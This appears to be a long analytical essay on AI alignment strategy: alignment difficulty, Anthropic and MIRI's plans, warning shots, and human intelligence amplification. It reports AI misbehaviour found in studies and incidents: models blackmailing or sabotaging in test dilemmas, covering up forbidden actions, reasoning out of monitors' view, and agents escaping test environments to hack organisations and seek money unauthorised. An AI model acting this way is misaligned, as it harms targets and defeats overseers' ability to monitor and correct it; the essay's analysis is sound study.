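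Another commenter estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that looked useful for the central problem. The commenter argued that these researchers would want to know if their projects obviously couldn't help, and would have noticed. Wentworth replied that people rarely insist their project will solve alignment. Instead, he said, they fall back on saying it is valuable anyway, perhaps as one part of a larger solution, without working out what that solution would need from it.

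A third answer compared alignment with the history of AI. For years, experts on language dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching unrelated to real understanding, but making the networks larger brought enormous progress. The commenter inferred that outsiders, and even experts, may be unable to tell which easy-looking work leads to the hard problem. Interpretability, the commenter thought, might now be in the position neural networks were in then. Wentworth mostly agreed about interpretability, and thought the field could plausibly handle the core problems given about ten times as long as it seems to have.

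That makes the disagreement partly about time. Another critic of the field accepted that many people, each searching where progress is easiest, would eventually solve alignment, but expected it to take far too long. Someone who expects little time can therefore reject research that someone who expects more time would sensibly fund, even if they agree on how hard alignment is.

The pessimists may have contributed to the pattern they complain about. One commenter, who respects MIRI, thought its declarations of defeat had discouraged people from the theoretical research it pioneered. The commenter thought they had also led people to reason that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so researchers might as well assume it is wrong. Yudkowsky attacked this comfortable reasoning.

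### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Anthropic's researcher could say that there was almost no evidence about which scenario was real. There is more now, though most of it concerns systems weaker than the ones people fear.

Hubinger's essay, which he adapted from an internal document, is the closest Anthropic's staff have come to updating the three scenarios. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He writes that if alignment required only training away easily detected bad behaviour, the world would be at the trivial or steam-engine end of Olah's graph, where he doesn't expect developers to fail. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, arguing that companies and governments might not take the danger seriously enough to solve even an easy problem.

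Easily detected failures seem to be getting easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to reduce, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. Their best methods greatly reduced the failures, carried over to tests the agents hadn't used, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

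If AI can do this much of the work, moderately hard worlds may be more winnable than they looked in 2023. But the experiment used failures that a benchmark can score and left out harder tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, so a sceptic could say that it searched very efficiently where progress is easy to measure rather than where it is most needed. Anthropic also notes that the tests are only stand-ins for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

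Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations matters more, because developers can't test every situation in advance. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

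A very different set of examples worked equally well with a small fraction of the data. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Although the assistant only advised in these examples, the trained model behaved better when it had to act itself, and it also did better on a broader audit. In another test, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

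These results fit quite well with a world where alignment is moderately hard, since the obvious method worked less well than hoped and a better one worked after some effort. But they also include a small example of how a hard world could look easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, so the blackmail test alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

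Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training can carry over, so the findings are compatible. Together, the two reports make the easiest worlds somewhat less likely. They are much weaker evidence about the hardest worlds, because the change Soares predicts would come in systems more capable than any of those studied.

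Good behaviour in current models is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, middling or hard, and that the chance of models behaving as well as they do now is 90% if it is easy, 80% if it is middling and 70% if it is hard. Seeing the good behaviour then raises their probability that alignment is easy from 33% to 37.5% and lowers their probability that it is hard from 33% to 29%. Optimists think the evidence is stronger. One commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that today's systems have shown that intelligence doesn't have to look like ruthless optimisation, which would be surprising if the pessimists' basic picture were right.

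Researchers who know all this still disagree strongly. At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky told Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new safety organisation, Resolution, that he thought current human institutions could not align superintelligence. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026).

The research bet for the harder intermediate scenarios has also changed. In 2023 Anthropic's best hope for them was mechanistic interpretability, and its interpretability team aimed to understand neural networks fully. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. Models have carried out cyberattacks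 on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Fewer people are now working towards full understanding, though the change doesn't show that it is impossible.

Part of the urgency comes from signs that models are getting harder to monitor. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and use methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

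A model that reasons silently may still be well aligned, but silent reasoning weakens Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenarios more than its plans for the others. The plan for the pessimistic scenarios is to raise the alarm, which depends on someone noticing the danger and being able to prove it, whereas safety training might still work on a model that nobody can monitor well.

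## MIRI's bet on an international halt

Anthropic plans to raise the alarm if alignment turns out to be practically impossible. MIRI has already concluded that nobody will solve alignment in time, and raising the alarm is now its main work. It wants governments to agree to a worldwide halt on developing more capable AI until someone finds a safe way forward. MIRI doesn't expect this to succeed, but it thinks its other options are worse.

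### Giving up on alignment in time

MIRI has changed course several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. Its last big research push began in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans.

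Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. That left less time for alignment research, and in a poll in autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years. But the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's essay in Time calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, told the senators that alignment might take generations of research and that time seemed to be running short.

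MIRI explained its new priorities in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarizes the change: MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about an agreement between governments. Bourgon wrote in the update that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. One colleague dissented, saying that MIRI was better suited to research and that they expected more from persuading company leaders than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

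In 2021, Yudkowsky feared that frightened officials would only race to build AI first. Their reception in 2023 was friendlier than MIRI had expected, which gave it reason to reconsider, and it settled on an international halt after comparing plans. Still, interest from officials, such as a senator taking notes at a forum, is far from a signed treaty.

MIRI also chose a smaller goal in case governments weren't ready to stop. It wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if leaders later decided they had to.

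### The book, the draft agreement and the campaign

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to win over politicians and the public. It became a bestseller, and several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. MIRI (2026) reports that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. The team is deliberately blunt, even if that means some officials stop inviting MIRI's staff to meetings. MIRI argues that only the "full unvarnished message" will persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as the ones it is asking for.

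In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction risk and planned cinema screenings and outdoor advertisements in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the campaign's video made viewers feel that extinction would be bad, which most of them already believed, but never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone. Another commenter thought the video was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

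*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the policy in a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's governance researchers had earlier compared four possible futures, including a lightly regulated one much like the present and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a halt was the only one of the four without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

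That comparison concerns how dangerous each future would be, and it doesn't make a halt more likely. The players in Arnold's puzzle experiment mistakenly judged an assumption more likely to be true because the level looked impossible without it. MIRI hasn't obviously made the same mistake, since it still calls the chance of success very low. But someone who reads only the comparison could easily conclude that a halt must be achievable.

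### What has to go right

A halt prevents catastrophe only if enough people worry about AI, the American and Chinese governments agree to it, each can check on the other, the agreement lasts, and somebody uses the time to make AI safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 50%, 20%, 60%, 50% and 50%, each given that the earlier conditions hold. The chance that the plan works is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5%.

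**Public concern** is the condition with the best evidence behind it. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. In their polling, 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo. About 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. But it would be wishful to treat support in polls as political will, since agreeing with a pollster takes no effort and few people may care enough to change their vote. MIRI reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said at a forum in April 2026 that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate.

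**Agreement between the US and China.** MIRI has compiled a memo of Chinese statements showing a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. But engaging on governance is a much smaller commitment than halting, and MIRI has an interest in reading such statements hopefully. The two governments began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Like MIRI's proposal, the *AI 2040* plan depends on both countries agreeing, though to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

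In a mathematical model of two competing firms, summarised in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by abandoning alone) ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Governments aren't firms, but the moderate case is encouraging for MIRI, because a believable promise to stop might be enough to move both sides from racing to stopping.

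MIRI divides the verification of a halt into tracking where AI chips are, making sure nobody uses them for large-scale training, and testing what AI models can do. These are engineering problems, and more work should help. But at the end of 2025 MIRI said its governance team had mostly studied whether such monitoring was possible and was only starting on the details, so verification may not be ready when leaders want it.

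**Durability.** Better algorithms are the greatest technical threat to a long halt. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team published an estimate that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60× per year, meaning that the computing power needed to match an existing AI system would fall to a sixtieth in a year. If a system needs 36,000 chips today, a rival could match it with 600 chips after one year and 10 after two. Inspectors can find 36,000 chips much more easily than 10. At 6× per year, the rival would still need 1,000 chips after two years.

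A LessWrong commenter had raised a related objection to MIRI's strategy in 2024, arguing that researchers improve algorithms mainly through small experiments, so a ban on record-breaking training runs would less than double the time available. A member of MIRI's staff replied that leaders who really understood the danger would adapt the rules as the technology changed. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the strategy also depend on leaders having that understanding. Inspectors would also have to police research, which is harder to detect than a data centre.

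Countries would also have strong reasons to cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, points out that whoever secretly built a controllable superintelligence could gain a tremendous advantage. He proposes that countries publicly agree to punish any cheater severely enough to outweigh its gains. The threat might deter a government that expects to get caught, but less so if that government also expects its superintelligence to protect it from punishment.

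A five-year halt may not be enough if alignment takes generations. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people should attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and would prefer to use the time to make humans smarter. Their plan therefore needs a second long shot, human intelligence enhancement, to succeed during the halt.

The conditions are linked, as Drexler argued about his own list. Public fear strong enough to produce a treaty would probably also make it last longer and bring in more money for verification. If the chances of agreement, verification and durability in the example rose to 30%, 80% and 70%, the overall chance would rise from 1.5% to 4.2%.

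### Whether the plan is a comfortable improbability

A critic can use MIRI's own earlier writing against its plan, which now depends on governments changing their approach to AI. The 2022 "dignity" post warned people not to adopt an unlikely assumption just because their plan needs it. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, mocked people who expected a very similar change, in which governments come to their senses about AI. He compared them to people who assume that their own political party will become popular, win power and carry out the policies they like.

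One reader of MIRI's strategy update predicted that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. A critic of its 2025 fundraising appeal said Yudkowsky had acknowledged that his policy might increase the risk of war. These harms would matter in worlds where alignment would have succeeded anyway, so MIRI can't ignore those worlds when it judges its plan.

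MIRI replies that it does not expect its plan to succeed. A staff member called its policy proposals "an incredible longshot" and wrote that MIRI's people mostly expected to die, but would keep trying as long as they could see viable paths. In the update, Bourgon repeated Yudkowsky's warning against piling up optimistic assumptions. MIRI also still supports a small amount of alignment research, and the off switch would be useful even if governments never agreed to a long halt.

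This reply answers the charge of self-deception, because a planner who says a plan will probably fail hasn't come to believe in it out of need. But the choice still depends on the claim that alignment is even less likely to succeed. Suppose a halt has a 1.5% chance of working and MIRI can raise that by a tenth, or 0.15 percentage points. If alignment has a 0.5% chance of arriving in time, raising that by a tenth adds only 0.05 points, and MIRI has chosen well. If alignment has a 30% chance, raising it by a tenth adds 3 points, twenty times as much as the work on a halt. Most of the dispute between MIRI and Anthropic's researchers could come from different estimates of alignment's chance of success.

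The reply would be stronger if MIRI had given a probability for each condition, so that outsiders could see which ones its hopes depend on. When a reader asked how donors should judge its speculative projects, an employee answered that the staff seemed "pretty calibrated" about what would work out, but gave no figures.

Some people who want AI development to stop think MIRI's route is too slow. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows it down. He argues that in many of the worlds where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or very careful pacing within 6 to 12 months. He recommends persuading AI companies to stop without waiting for governments, or lobbying the state of California. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that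 won't produce results in time.

A related dispute concerns companies that stop alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigners who focus on getting people to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz disagrees, but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear.

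### Soares's argument about warning shots

A warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI incident, might quickly improve MIRI's chances by frightening governments into agreeing to a halt after years of argument had failed to persuade them. Soares argued against this hope in a 2022 post.

His evidence was the response to COVID-19. In early 2021 he had advised people to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. He had in mind a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this was an easier problem than AI, because the pandemic had killed millions of people and the only support for the research came from a handful of scientists who found it interesting. Yet despite "valiant effort", he wrote, campaigners had achieved approximately nothing. He therefore saw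 little reason to expect governments to act on AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it and where the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

He considered the reply that advisers who understand the danger would be more senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that such advisers have much influence. He argued that anyone who relied on warning shots needed to explain why sensible voices would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

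Several readers thought he was generalizing too much from one case. A commenter listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and leftover Soviet weapons, which the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped to secure. The commenter expected the response to a warning shot to depend on whether the event was sudden, whether it threatened decision-makers personally, and whether influential advisers had a response ready. Others doubted that the effort after COVID had been so valiant, since nobody had listed the campaigns involved. A British commenter had found pandemic policy easy to influence.

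One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than any of those threats, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. This is a good reason not to expect a global halt after a warning shot, but a weaker reason to expect governments to do nothing, because they could take smaller steps without outdoing their past record. The pandemic may also have needed more time to affect policy. President Trump restricted federal funding for gain-of-function research in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, although that was far from the global ban Soares had wanted.

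A warning shot could also make things worse by convincing governments that AI is powerful and that they need to invest much more in it.

People who take warning shots seriously mostly argue that we should prepare for them. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore describes how ChatGPT changed her plans. She had spent years working out what different AI abilities would imply, so this one event led her to a series of conclusions. People who haven't done that thinking may draw none from the same event. robo (2024), in *robo's Shortform*, similarly complains that public interest caught campaigners unprepared in 2023, and that almost nobody was working out what governments should do if 40% of people became seriously afraid of losing control of AI.

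The value of having a draft treaty ready depends heavily on this dispute, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious warning shot while there is still time to act. If a halt then follows 5% of the time with a plan ready and 1% of the time without one, having the plan raises the chance of a halt by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points. If Soares is right and the figures are more like 0.3% and 0.1%, it raises the chance by 0.08 points, a twentieth as much.

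### The summer of 2026 as a test

A warning shot of some kind came soon. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incidents had been much worse than its first announcements implied. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models were on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, and nobody had told them to do this. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, as early as April. One model had tried to obtain money without permission.

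An answer in the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives a useful standard. An adequate warning shot would show a model with impressive abilities getting round security in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. The 2026 incidents came fairly close, but the damage was apparently limited, and a sceptic can blame careless containment instead of the models' aims. They were a weak warning compared with a pandemic, so the response to them can't settle how people would respond to a disaster.

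The US government acted in June, before OpenAI had told the public about the incidents. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes two measures. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had abilities like those that had led to the action against Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The models' abilities seem to have prompted the June measures, so the measures count against the idea that governments act only after an accident, but they provide little evidence about the effect of warning shots.

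The June measures are a step towards an off switch but not towards a halt. They showed that a government can take a leading model away from its users within days. But Anthropic had already trained those models, and withdrawing them didn't stop anyone from training better ones. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement and involved no other country. Secrecy is also a problem, because a rival power can't verify restraint without knowing how the testing framework works. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was still withholding those details in early November.

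In July, leading AI researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Import AI lists chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Anthropic's chief executive. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises the letter for asking only for groundwork, so that people could sign without thinking it was time to slow down. The letter is a step towards a halt, because a halt needs verification, and it is evidence that researchers were changing their minds. In 2022 a commenter on Soares's post pointed to a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. But the letter appeared at about the same time as OpenAI's disclosure,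 so the incidents may have had little to do with it.

World leaders followed in September with "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but said the situation needed practical solutions. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, wanted companies to immediately limit the use of AI to improve AI. The leaders' statement is some evidence of political will, but not of willingness to accept the sacrifices a halt would require.

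The European Commission's planned investigations are the clearest reaction to the incidents themselves. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission intended to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Investigating whether two companies broke existing rules is not a step towards a halt, since they could pay a fine, improve their containment and carry on. It could still help indirectly if it established that regulators may inspect what companies do before release, though some lawyers think a research exemption puts pre-release testing outside the Act.

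Andy Burnham's proposal is closer in form to MIRI's goal. On 30 November the British prime minister called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would be a step towards the kind of agreement a halt needs, because the US and China both belong to the G20 and shared disclosure rules could be a first part of verification. But it would not require anyone to stop, and countries could sign it instead of stopping.

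Soares was too pessimistic if he meant that governments would do approximately nothing. But 2026 provides almost no evidence about whether a warning shot can produce a halt. Suppose he would have given a 99% chance that no halt would follow within five months of a limited incident, and a hopeful critic would have given 95%. The absence of a halt then favours Soares by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1.

The harder question for MIRI is whether to wait for an incident that would make a halt easier to achieve. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause only if an incident about ten times as severe as the hack of Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's agents attacked, happens within six months. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of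 waiting for another warning shot. MIRI's approach fits either view fairly well, because a draft treaty and a better-informed public are useful before an incident and even more so afterward. But if Jurkovic is right about how soon superintelligence could arrive, a compact that countries negotiate during 2027 may come too late.

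## Human intelligence amplification when time may be short

Yudkowsky and Soares hope people will use a halt to make humans smarter. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to genetics, wants work on intelligence amplification to speed up now, whether or not a halt comes. People often tell him that AGI will arrive too soon for this work to matter. He replied in August with *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026).

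Reprogenetics means choosing or changing the genes that children inherit. Companies already screen IVF embryos with polygenic scores, which add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen wants much stronger methods, such as growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, selecting whole chromosomes, and running repeated rounds of selection or gene editing in the laboratory. He would like parents to have the option of giving a child an expected IQ of about 175, five standard deviations above average, though he is still investigating whether that is feasible.

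The strong methods of reprogenetics don't exist yet, and children born using them would need another 15 or 20 years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if AGI arrives within 15 years, reprogenetics will be almost totally useless.

### What a pause is for

Benson-Tilsen says he is playing to an out. He thinks alignment is too hard for present researchers to solve quickly, so working faster on it isn't a feasible out. But he thinks the field lacks insight, not money, so a generation with many more brilliant people might succeed. If even they couldn't solve alignment, they might find another way to avoid catastrophe, such as a lasting ban on AGI.

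He considers a pause in AGI research a top priority, but argues that it would be wasted if nobody were preparing a lasting solution. A ban would probably not stop every kind of research, so the danger would keep growing. He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which helps only if somebody is also patching the hull.

He adds that if there is only one long-term out, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as extending the pause by a year. Suppose a pause removes all risk for 30 years, AGI then has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and amplified people find a solution in year 40. Humanity has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of getting through the ten dangerous years. That chance rises to 33% if either the solution comes five years earlier or the pause lasts five years longer.

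Calling those extra years "wasted" is too strong, since everyone would have lived through them and ordinary researchers might use them well. Wentworth thought that much more time might be enough. But anyone who shares Benson-Tilsen's view of alignment still needs an answer to his question.

### The value of ten years

His main calculation compares a rescue in year 40 with a rescue in year 50. The earlier one helps only if AGI would have arrived in between. If *h* is the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before, then

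Gain = (1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

Benson-Tilsen works this out for rates of 5% and 10%. The other two rows use the same formula:

| Hazard rate | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Chance of no AGI by year 50 | Gain from the earlier rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

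If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is an even chance that it arrives within 14 years, and at 10% within 7. So the plan can be worth something even to a person who thinks it will probably be ready too late. Benson-Tilsen argues against being more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. A steady annual rate of just over 10% implies that level of confidence, and the gain is still about one percentage point. At 20%, the gain is almost zero.

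An earlier model of his, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), allows for uncertainty about how long the amplified people would take. It assumes they make no progress on alignment for 20 years after the method exists, then have to complete ten stages of research that take two years each on average. With a 5% hazard rate, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 20 lowers it by 3.2.

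### Being unsure of the hazard rate

Few people can be certain that the rate is 20%. Suppose someone is 90% sure of that but gives a 10% chance to a world where AGI is much harder to build and the rate is 2%. The expected gain is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 0.8 points

Nearly all of the gain comes from the slow world. Averaging the two rates first would hide this, because a single rate of 18.2% gives a gain of only 0.03 points. That calculation ignores the evidence from forty years without AGI, which would make it almost certain that we were in the slow world.

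This is a legitimate way to play to an out because the planner gives the slow world a 10% probability and doesn't start assuming it is the real one. It would become a comfortable improbability if the planner quoted the 8.2 points without multiplying them by that 10%.

The chance of a pause matters in the same way. If AGI has a 20% hazard rate but there is a 5% chance of a 30-year pause first, the earlier rescue gains 9.6 points in the worlds with a pause and about 0.5 points overall. RobertM, who curated the essay on LessWrong, expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, at least without a successful pause. He thought the argument should persuade even people with "pretty confidently short timelines", meaning those who are fairly sure AGI will arrive soon. That is right only if they still give some probability to slow progress toward AGI or a long pause.

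### Whether it would work, and for whom

The calculation assumes that amplification works, that it is enough to save humanity, and that it doesn't speed up AGI. It also assumes that AGI would be fatal and that nothing else would prevent it. Several of these simplifications are explicit in the 2022 model, and in *New cause area* Benson-Tilsen calls some of its background assumptions "rather questionable".

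If the biology has a 50% chance of working, and the people it produces then have a 40% chance of finding a solution, every gain shrinks to a fifth. The 5.2 points become 1.0, and the uncertain planner's 0.8 becomes 0.17. By Gowers's arithmetic, even 0.17 points would save more than 13 million lives in expectation, but bringing the technology forward by a decade would take a whole field of people who could have done something else.

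One commenter on the essay doubted the biology, arguing that researchers have measured small effects of individual variants, but combining hundreds of them could have side effects that take decades to show up. Benson-Tilsen asked which details were unsound. He told another commenter that the variants' effects on intelligence appear to simply add up within about two standard deviations of the average. That is useful evidence for modest gains, but his target is five standard deviations. He argues that a child at that level would still be within the human range, because one-in-a-million geniuses already exist. He admits that this part of his thinking is unfinished.

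Intelligence alone might also not be enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks wisdom, sanity and creativity are probably harder to amplify. He therefore wants the technology to reach many families, and hopes some of the resulting people will have those qualities by chance.

Several commenters worried that clever people would build AGI sooner. One said that drawing brilliant people into thinking about AGI had already been tried, and had accelerated AI. Another argued that if more people are building AGI than trying to make it safe, raising everyone's intelligence helps the builders more. Suppose amplified people start work in year 30 and find a solution in year 40, but others of their generation join AI companies and raise the annual chance of AGI from 5% to 9.75% for those ten years. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is then 7.7%, the same as the chance of reaching year 50 if the rate had stayed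 at 5%. Their solution would be no more likely to arrive in time than one that came ten years later without speeding up AGI.

Benson-Tilsen replied that humanity is short of people who are both wise and very smart, and that his plan can at least supply the intelligence. He also thinks a credible route to abundance through smarter humans might weaken the case for building AGI, though he presumes this effect is small. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) deliberately leaves out the ways amplification could raise the risk. In it, he admits he had always assumed that more brainpower is good, which is a warning sign in anyone choosing an out. To his credit, he then wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every reason he could think of why amplification might increase the risk.

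### How soon AGI might arrive

Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean a system that could improve itself and probably take over the world soon after someone created it. He hasn't heard a convincing case that researchers have found most of the ideas needed to build one. He thinks today's models got most of their abilities by imitating human work, still need far more examples than people do, and are worse than people at inventing good new concepts. He also expects AI to help little with the most important research, because writing code isn't what limits that research.

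Recent evidence is mostly against him on the speed of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3, but if horizons double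 every four months, models would close that gap in about five months.

But the progress has come mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Benson-Tilsen's picture quite well. A commenter on his essay pointed out that his main arguments dated from 2023 and 2025, and models had since discovered new theorems. He replied that he had never expressed much doubt about theorem proving. That may be true, but new proofs are some evidence that models can invent good concepts.

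His claim about AI research is also open to question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will speed up the crucial research by more than ten times, so a doubling doesn't refute him, but it would reduce the benefit of his plan. If the hazard rate was 5% at the old pace, a permanent doubling would raise it to about 9.75% and cut the gain from 5.2 points to 1.1.

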